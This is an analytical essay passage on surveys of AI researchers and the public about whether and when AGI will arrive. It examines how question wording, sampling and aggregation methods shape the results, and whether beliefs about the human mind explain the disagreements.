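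Two other votes from the same day support his suspicion. Only 15 of 110 voters (14%) said that people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and 19 of 89 (21%) said the same of the brain's basic operations, or "mental steps". If everyone who voted on the brain's architecture also voted on "every other aspect of human intelligence", then at least 22 of the 50 people who said that machines would never simulate every aspect of intelligence also gave a date by which people would know enough about the brain's architecture to simulate thought. They must have believed either that human intelligence includes something besides thought or that people would never manage to use the knowledge.

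Müller and Bostrom ran a poll in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses, a response rate of 31%. The respondents were participants in PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (43), participants in two conferences on AGI (72), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (26) and authors from among the hundred most cited in the field (29). The results page on the PT-AI site shows that 107 of the 170 respondents were computer scientists and 20 were philosophers.

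The poll defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that it would exist, or ticked "never". Two people ticked "never" for 10%, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%. Someone who ticked it only for 90% may still think HLMI will probably arrive, since they could put the probability as high as 89%. Only the two who ticked it for 10% were close to ruling HLMI out.

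Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Most of them probably still gave a year by which they saw a 50% chance of HLMI, since only seven people ticked "never" for that question. Some may have meant that no single method would be enough.

In August 2018, the AI companies GoodAI and SingularityNET polled people at a conference on human-level AI in Prague. The World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* reports that 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within ten years and 2% thought it would never exist. The speakers were more cautious. Irakli Beridze, who headed a United Nations centre on AI, said that nobody could claim with authority that AGI would happen at all.

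In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published on AI or machine learning. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, 3.9% (four people) said that nobody can build it and 22.3% said that it already exists.

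| Poll | Who answered | What machines would have to do | Who said "never" or "impossible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 conference participants | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 responses from four groups | Do most human professions as well as a typical person | 1.2%, 4.1% or 16.5%, for a 10%, 50% or 90% chance |
| GoodAI and SingularityNET, 2018 | People at a conference on human-level AI | Reach human level | 2% |
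| Cybernews, 2026 | 103 published researchers | Do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 3.9% |

The polls in the table differ too much to show whether doubt declined after 2006. The people in Prague had chosen to attend a conference about building human-level AI, and participants in the AGI conferences supplied 42% of Müller and Bostrom's responses. A machine could also do most jobs without simulating every aspect of intelligence, so a person could have said "never" in 2006 and given a date in 2012 without changing their mind. At AI@50, the share of "never" answers ranged from 14% to 41% across questions put to the same audience on the same day. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, it ranged from 1% to 17% depending on the probability stated in the question. Wording alone could therefore account for much of the difference between the polls.

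The better recent samples suggest that few AI researchers rule out intelligent machines. Dreksler and colleagues found that hardly any of the researchers they surveyed did, though the survey's definition of intelligence required much less than AGI. This makes it believable that, as Reese reports, nearly all of his guests thought general intelligence was possible. But these findings don't show that nearly all researchers think someone is bound to build it.

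### Whether AGI is inevitable

In a University College London survey of AI researchers in June and July 2024, 51% of respondents agreed with the statement "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the 4,260 complete responses. The survey went to 99,516 people chosen at random from a list of researchers with recent papers in AI and related fields.

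"Inevitable" is a stronger word than "likely". A researcher who is 95% sure that AGI will come, but thinks a war or a ban could prevent it, should disagree with the statement. The 24% therefore includes people who expect AGI, and nobody knows how many. In one comparison, O'Donovan and colleagues call researchers who don't think AGI is inevitable "AGI non-believers", which makes them sound more sceptical than their answers show.

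O'Donovan and colleagues left AGI undefined because researchers dispute its meaning. Someone who thinks AGI must be conscious may have disagreed for that reason, while someone with a looser standard may have thought AGI was almost here. As Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* points out, O'Donovan and colleagues also did not ask when AGI would arrive, and they ran the survey before reasoning models appeared. The survey is much larger than Reese's set of podcast guests, but its 51% doesn't contradict his 97%, because his guests only had to say whether general intelligence was possible.

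### Doubting a method

Many researchers who think AGI is possible doubt that today's methods will produce it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling up means building larger models of the present kind, with more data and computing power.

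The respondents who make up the 76% could still think that a different design would succeed, although commentators sometimes cite the figure as evidence that experts do not believe in AGI. The podcast guests who said no when Reese asked about existing techniques could think so too. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, 32.5% of respondents expected important contributions to HLMI from methods that were "currently completely unknown".

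The Cybernews survey shows the difference most clearly because the same people answered both questions. According to Playtech, 52.4% thought AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, and 3.9% thought it impossible. So at least 50 of the 103 researchers thought current methods were not enough but did not call AGI impossible. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought a breakthrough was necessary for superintelligence, which would far exceed the best human experts.

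AGI could need a breakthrough and still arrive soon. Two thirds of the Cybernews respondents said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 19 of them must also have said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough, since the two groups add up to more than the whole sample. Some of them presumably expected the breakthrough soon. Others may have answered carelessly, because at least three people said that AGI exists without saying that current methods are enough to produce it.

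Answers about "current approaches" also go out of date as the approaches change. Developers have added new kinds of training to language models, and researchers may disagree about whether the result is a bigger version of the same thing or a new method.

### Two definitions and two very different dates

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers about timing, each time inviting people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 people answered. Its standard for HLMI is much higher than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether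 the machines were feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them.

This is also a higher standard than most definitions of AGI. It includes physical work such as surgery and wiring a house, and it requires machines to be cheaper than people. A researcher might expect a program to match people at every kind of reasoning decades before robots can do all of this.

Other respondents, chosen at random, answered a question about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The forecasts for the two questions differed by decades, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. The table gives the year in which the researchers' combined probability reached 50%.

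| Survey | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are so far apart. They point out that only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, the people asked about occupations had also considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. People probably see the obstacles more vividly when they picture a particular difficult job than when they read the phrase "every task".

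The form of the question also affected the answers, as it did in Dreksler and colleagues' survey of machine experience. Some of the 2023 respondents gave the year in which HLMI would reach a stated probability, and their combined answers put a 50% chance 17 years away. Others gave the probability for a stated year, and their combined answers put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same speed, the median area would reach that level in 19 years.

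Reports often call 2047 the median researcher's estimate, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls it a median too. It is actually the result of two calculations. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both require judgement. The analyst first fits a smooth curve to the three points that each person gave, to show how that person's probability rises over time. The analyst then combines the curves. AI Impacts takes their average,

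F(*t*) = [F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + F_N(*t*)] / *N*,

where F₁(*t*) is the first person's probability that HLMI will be feasible by year *t*, and *N* is the number of people. The published date is the year in which F(*t*) reaches 50%.

The date when the researchers' average probability reaches 50% can differ from the median of their individual 50% dates. Suppose three researchers give probabilities of 90%, 40% and 35% for general AI by 2040. The average is 55%, so the published date would be earlier than 2040. But two of the three would not reach 50% until after 2040, so the median date would be after 2040.

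The curves, known as gamma distributions, also approach 100% over time, so they cannot represent someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never be feasible. The combined forecast therefore reaches 50% eventually, whatever people think about whether HLMI is possible, and its dates are evidence only about timing.

AI Impacts published its latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The details here come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024, and about 10% replied. The researchers who ran the survey think staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts draws its names from. The answers were 21 months old when they were published. At the end of 2024 researchers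 expected HLMI in 2042, and they may expect it sooner now.

The changes in the forecasts over time are a problem for Reese's explanation. The date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts invited authors from more conferences in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that the newcomers' opinions were similar to the others'. Nobody asked the researchers whether they had changed their minds about the nature of people, but it is hard to believe that many of them became mechanists in sixteen months. More likely, the forecasts changed because the researchers had seen what the new systems could do.

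If nearly all AI researchers believe that people are machines, as Reese says, that belief can't explain why they disagree about the future of AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI systems could one day improve themselves repeatedly, but disagreed about when, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies.

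### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. AI Impacts had invited roughly 20,000 people. Interviewed for Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that some questions required respondents to assume that HLMI will eventually be built, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions.

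The objection applies to questions about what happens after HLMI arrives. Müller and Bostrom had asked such questions, telling respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and then asking how good or bad it would be for humanity. The objection doesn't apply directly to the dates in the table, since the only assumption in the HLMI timing question was that science would continue undisturbed.

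An "if" does not make a question unfair, because people can say what they would do if their house caught fire without expecting a fire. But when someone quotes the answers without the "if", a researcher who doubts that HLMI will ever exist appears to be predicting its effects.

Dietterich's refusal suggests a more serious problem for the timing results. If people who doubt HLMI are more likely to give up when they see such questions, those who remain will be more confident than the field as a whole. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers took part at similar rates, which is reassuring about the characteristics they could check, but they could not check what non-respondents think about HLMI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

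Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider human extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask. This is a fair defence of the survey's subject, but it doesn't address the complaint that the survey assumes HLMI will exist. A simple remedy would be to first ask everyone how likely HLMI is ever to exist, allowing 0% as an answer, and then report later answers separately for people who think it unlikely.

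### When Americans expected AGI before the experts did

In 2018 the American public expected AGI much sooner than AI researchers did. If most of the public thinks people are more than machines, and doubts AGI for that reason, its forecasts should have been later. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, gives the forecasts of 2,000 Americans. The median respondent gave a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe also combined the answers using the method AI Impacts had applied to researchers' forecasts. The public's combined probability reached 50% in 2026, 35 years before the researchers' date of 2061.

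However, the two groups were answering questions about different machines. Zhang and Dafoe asked the public about machines that do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". The researchers were asked about machines that beat human workers at every task. Driving better than the average person is much easier than working better and more cheaply than every professional in every trade, so the public's date should have been earlier even if the two groups had otherwise agreed.

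Zhang and Dafoe doubt that the definitions explain the gap, but neither of their two reasons is convincing. They think the gap is too large, but changing "every task" to "every occupation" moved the researchers' own date by 75 years in 2016, more than twice the 35 years that separate them from the public. They also write that they had found similar results in a pilot survey with the researchers' definition, but the pilot, as they quote it, asked about computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is again a much lower standard than the researchers were given.

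Zhang and Dafoe asked the public for probabilities by fixed years. AI Impacts found that this form of question produces later dates among researchers, and used it for only half of its respondents. The public's date would therefore probably have been even earlier if Zhang and Dafoe had used the same mixture of questions.

Two other results also suggest that people with technical training are more doubtful about HLMI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh asked AI experts and readers of a news article about AI for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of HLMI. Zhang and Dafoe report that the median expert said 2061 and the median reader 2039. Among Zhang and Dafoe's own respondents, the 195 with degrees in computer science or engineering gave a median probability of 73% for HLMI by 2068, compared with 88% for those without such degrees. Both groups had read the same definition, so its wording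 can't explain the difference between them.

Three quarters of the 2,000 Americans surveyed gave AGI at least a 70% chance by 2068, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people think it impossible. According to Pew, 83% of Americans believe in a soul or spirit. If both percentages hold for US adults in general, at least 58% believe in a soul or spirit and also think that machines will probably outdo the typical person at almost all economically relevant work by 2068.

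### When the experts expected more

More recent results show the opposite. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of predictions, surveys the general public and a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) aims to track their beliefs about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects through monthly surveys. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts, according to Portfolio. In the institute's June 2026 report, the experts expected AI that can do eight-hour tasks in 2030, and the public expected it in 2037.

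Reese's explanation predicts this result. But the result does not show that the public has become more sceptical since 2018, because different people answered and an eight-hour task is a far more modest goal than almost all economically relevant work. The experts are also a different group from the researchers whom AI Impacts surveys. Those researchers' expected date for HLMI, however, moved from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away at the end of 2024. If the public's expectations changed less, the experts could have come to expect earlier dates than the public even if nobody changed their beliefs about the mind.

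The wording of the institute's questions also matters, because some asked experts to predict what other members of the panel would say. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, the institute corrected its report after critics pointed out that it had presented one such answer as a probability. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI in 2030, not that rapid progress by then had a 23% chance. An expert who was certain of rapid progress but expected most colleagues to be slow to admit it could give the same answer.

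Experts and the public also differ on questions where a person's view of the mind should not matter. Portfolio reports that experts predicted generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. Belief in an immortal soul gives a person no reason to doubt that office workers will use chatbots to draft letters. Experts probably gave higher figures because they follow the technology more closely or are more enthusiastic about it, and either could also explain why they expect machines to manage eight-hour tasks sooner.

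## Whether the two beliefs go together in the same people

Even if AI researchers are more likely than the public both to think that people are machines and to expect AGI, that doesn't show that one belief leads to the other. Groups can differ in unrelated ways. For example, basketball players are taller than accountants and know less about tax law, but their height isn't the reason they know less about it.

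Suppose a pollster puts both questions to 100 researchers and 100 members of the public and gets the following answers. The numbers are invented.

| | Expect AGI | Doubt AGI | Share who expect AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who think people are machines | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| Researchers who don't | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| Members of the public who think people are machines | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Members of the public who don't | 32 | 48 | 40% |

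In this example, 80 researchers and 20 members of the public think that people are machines, and 90 researchers and 40 members of the public expect AGI. Within each group, those who think people are machines are as likely to expect AGI as those who don't. Someone who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that researchers expect AGI because they think people are machines. Statisticians call this the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring a link between individuals' beliefs from a difference between groups.

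Asking each person both questions doesn't prevent the mistake if the pollster then combines researchers with the public. Of the 100 people in the table who think that people are machines, 80% expect AGI, compared with 50% of the 100 who don't. The 30-point difference arises only because most of those who think people are machines are researchers. A fair test has to make the comparison separately among researchers and among the public.

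A link within each group still wouldn't show which belief came first. Someone might decide that people are machines because they already expect a machine that can do whatever people do. A third factor, such as general confidence in science, could also produce both beliefs.

### Correlations among philosophers

Philosophers' views of the mind are related to their views on religion and free will. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* lists the strongest correlations between the answers 931 philosophers gave to its 2009 survey. Atheism and physicalism had a correlation of 0.39. If atheists and physicalists each made up half of a group, a correlation of that size would mean that about 70% of the atheists and 30% of the others were physicalists. Rejecting physicalism also had a correlation of 0.39 with believing in a kind of free will incompatible with determinism.

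The 2009 survey did not ask about AI, but the 2020 one did. Its organisers scored each answer from −2 for rejecting a view to 2 for accepting it, and calculated how closely the scores correlated. Physicalism accounted for an average of 3.5% of the variation in the other answers. This tied with belief in God for the highest share, but it corresponds to a typical correlation of only about 0.19. The average covers a hundred answers, many on subjects such as ethics or time, so the link between physicalism and machine consciousness could be much stronger.

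The closest reported results are for more specific questions. SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a personal blog post, reports weak correlations between saying that future AI systems will be conscious, that a person would survive having their mind uploaded, and that Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese. If one underlying view of the mind as a machine produced all these answers, the correlations should have been strong.

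The totals also limit how far the answers can overlap. With people who skipped the questions included in the totals, 37% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future AI, 29% towards functionalism and 16% towards understanding in the Chinese room. If the same philosophers had answered all three questions, at least a fifth of those who expected conscious AI would not have chosen functionalism, and more than half would not have said the room understands. The overlaps are approximate because these questions were optional for many respondents.

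These results are all about consciousness or understanding, and the survey had no question about AGI. The correlations therefore test only whether people who think the mind is physical are more willing to believe in conscious machines, which is half of Reese's explanation.

### A survey of AI experts' beliefs

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that asked AI experts questions closer to Reese's. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The 111 respondents were mostly academics, with some engineers and about ten AI safety specialists. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

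Fifty-seven percent of the respondents agreed with the statement that some AI systems, now or in the future, may be "moral patients", meaning that they have a welfare of their own that people should care about. This is only a rough guide to a person's view of the mind, since mechanists and dualists could each answer either way. But people who think that only humans can have the kind of mind that matters morally should disagree.

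| Pair of statements | Correlation |
|---|---|
| AIs may be moral patients; existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 0.13, not significant |
| AIs may be moral patients; AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | −0.01, not significant |
| AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives; AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 0.22 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control; AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | −0.29 |
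| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI; AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | −0.31 |

The experts' opinions about moral patients were almost unrelated to their opinions about AGI. The survey could detect moderate correlations, since people who thought that existing methods can produce AGI were less likely to consider AGI too distant to worry about. But it was too small to rule out a modest correlation. The published significance levels imply that roughly 80 people answered each pair of statements, and with that many, a measured correlation of 0.13 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.1 and 0.34.

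Part of the 0.13 correlation probably comes from mixing groups, as in the invented example. The safety specialists agreed more than the academics that AIs may be moral patients (4.29 against 3.29 on average) and that existing methods can produce AGI (3.57 against 2.40). These differences would produce a correlation of about 0.07 in the whole sample even if the two opinions were unrelated within every group.

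The two statements about goals and drives were more closely related to the one about AGI's distance, but they concern future AI systems, not people. An expert who expects powerful AI soon may find it easier to imagine a system with aims of its own. The correlation of 0.22 was also only just significant. Nine statements make 36 pairs, so about two would pass the usual test by chance even if all the opinions were unrelated.

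None of the statements was about whether AGI is possible. One concerned only existing methods, and "too far away to be worth worrying about" combines an opinion about timing with one about priorities. So although Field's results don't support Reese's explanation, they don't test it directly.

### Interviews with researchers who thought AGI would never come

Asking people why they doubt AGI is another way to find out whether their view of the mind is the reason. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 and published most of the conversations on a site called *Interviews*. Gates chose 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences and found the other five through recommendations. Like Reese, Gates talked to researchers at length, but the mostly random selection makes these interviews a better guide to the field than a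 list of podcast guests.

Gates described AI systems with enough mental ability to replace people in all current jobs, such as an AI chief executive or an AI scientist, and asked whether this would ever happen and, if so, when. At some point in the conversation, 73 researchers (75%) said that it would. Another 21 (22%) said only that it would not. Reese reported far fewer dissenters, perhaps partly because some of his guests were asked only whether general intelligence was possible.

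Those who thought AGI would never come most often said they couldn't see it happening given current progress in AI. That is a doubt about technology rather than the mind. One of Field's respondents similarly wrote that neural techniques could never produce AGI.

The summary of findings in *Interviews* gives only the most common reason. It does not report how many researchers appealed to consciousness or anything else about human minds, or how many thought AGI would cost too much. At most 30 of the 97 could have rejected AGI because of the nature of the mind, since only 30 ever said it wouldn't happen. Readers could get a more exact figure by counting, because 83 of the researchers agreed to share their transcripts and Gates has also published quotations sorted by theme.

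The way Gates introduced the question may have encouraged technical answers. Gates talked about ten years of progress in deep learning, the money and talent going into the field, and possible improvements in hardware, but not about minds or consciousness. A researcher who had just heard this would naturally talk about whether progress would continue. Some may have had philosophical doubts they didn't mention.

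Nine of the 30 researchers who said AGI would not happen also gave a date by which it might. Four put it more than 200 years away, three between 50 and 200 years, and two within 50 years. Gates's team checked four of these nine conversations and found that the researcher gave the date after the denial, so these researchers may have changed their minds as they talked. People can revise a guess about engineering during a conversation more easily than a settled conviction that they have a soul.

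Opinions also varied by research area, with computer vision researchers less likely than others to say that AGI would happen (a correlation of −0.33). There is no obvious reason for them to be more religious or dualist than their colleagues, so the difference may come from working on especially hard problems. But the team compared so many characteristics that some would have appeared related by chance, and one person assigned most of the labels, which nobody systematically checked.

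### Researchers who want to build intelligent machines

People who aim to build intelligent machines may have chosen that work because they already thought it could succeed. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on this from 303 researchers who completed its survey between November 2024 and January 2025. They were a convenience sample, recruited through mailing lists and social media, and worked in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience, linguistics and other fields.

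Only 16.2% of respondents, or about 49 people, chose "creating intelligent technology" as one of their research goals. They were more likely than the others to say that current systems based on large language models are intelligent, and that similar future systems will be. The association for current systems was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since about 29% of the whole sample called current systems intelligent, an association of this strength means that at most about 50% of those with this goal said so, compared with about 25% of the rest.

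Self-selection could explain this difference. If people who believe in intelligent machines are more likely to try to build them, the builders will be more confident than their colleagues even if their work teaches them nothing about the question. Working on such machines could also make people more confident, because people tend to judge their own work kindly. Højer and colleagues asked about goals and opinions at the same time, so their results can't show which came first.

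The survey also shows that working in AI is different from wanting to build an intelligent machine. Respondents who named "AI" as their main field were among the most sceptical, with about 73% denying that current systems are intelligent. If AI attracts people who already believe in thinking machines, we might expect these respondents to be among the most willing to call the systems intelligent. They may have known the systems' weaknesses better, or used the word "intelligent" more strictly.

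Their objections, like those of the researchers Gates interviewed, were largely about performance. Of all respondents, 83% considered reasoning important for intelligence and 59% thought current systems lacked it. For generalisation, the ability to handle new kinds of data and situations, the figures were 86% and 54%. In comments, some respondents added that an intelligent system would have to be alive or conscious, but only 35 of the 303 proposed any further criteria.

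The sceptics generally didn't think that only humans are intelligent, either. When Højer and colleagues asked which of a range of animals and artificial systems were intelligent, more respondents chose ants than language models. Every living thing on the list except the amoeba was chosen more often than any artificial system. Many of these researchers evidently see an important difference between organisms and current machines, but they group humans with other organisms. This resembles Reese's middle answer, "animals", though a respondent could also call ants intelligent for the practical reason that they find food and build nests.

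The survey had no questions about whether people are machines or whether AGI is possible. Its results can support the idea that researchers' ambitions and opinions go together, but they can't show that a mechanical view of the mind explains either.

### Why researchers and the public differ

Wording probably accounts for most of the gap Reese reports, since Dreksler and colleagues found a far smaller one when they asked both groups the same question about machine experience. Wording can also affect one group more than the other, for instance if computer scientists understand "machine" more broadly than other people do. The groups could then agree about how the mind works and still give opposite answers. A pollster could test this by asking half of each group whether people are machines, and the other half whether everything the mind does results from physical processes in the body. If wording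 is responsible, the groups should differ less on the second question.

Religion may well explain why the groups differ about the soul, since AI researchers are much less religious than the American public. Philosophers' religious views also predict whether they accept physicalism, with a correlation of 0.39. But Dreksler and colleagues found no significant link between being religious and expecting machines to have experiences in the future.

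That result is a problem for Reese's explanation, though not a decisive one. If religion affects people's expectations of AI only by changing their view of the mind, the correlation between religion and expectations should be about the product of two others: the correlation between religion and physicalism, and the correlation between physicalism and expectations. If the first is 0.39 and the second is a fairly strong 0.5, the product is about 0.2. If the second is only 0.3, the product is about 0.12, which could easily go undetected in a survey of a few hundred people. The lack of a clear religious difference therefore counts against a strong influence of people's view of the mind on their forecasts, but is compatible with a weak one.

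The groups also differ in age and sex. About 90% of the researchers Gates interviewed were men, and their average age was around 31. These differences may have little effect on philosophical opinions. Daily Nous' *What Predicts Professional Philosophers’ Views?* reports on a study of 314 philosophers in which age, gender and income did not predict their views. But age or gender might matter more among people who, unlike philosophers, don't spend their careers arguing about such questions.

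Selection into the field and training within it are harder to separate, because either would make AI researchers' opinions differ from the public's. If training were responsible, opinions should change as careers advance. Among the researchers Gates interviewed, those who had started their doctorates longer ago were somewhat more likely to say that AGI would happen, with a correlation of 0.24. But in the survey by Højer and colleagues, about 77% of senior researchers denied that current language models are intelligent, while 56% of students thought that they are.

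These results are compatible, since a senior researcher may have great confidence in the field's future but little in its latest products. But neither is good evidence about the effect of training. The field changed between the decades in which these researchers began their careers, and those who lost faith in AI may have left before anyone could survey them. Researchers could learn more by asking the same AI students, at the start and end of their degree, whether people are machines and whether AGI is possible, and by asking students of other subjects the same questions for comparison. If the AI students already differed from the others at the start, selection would be responsible. If the difference appeared during the degree, training would be the more likely cause.
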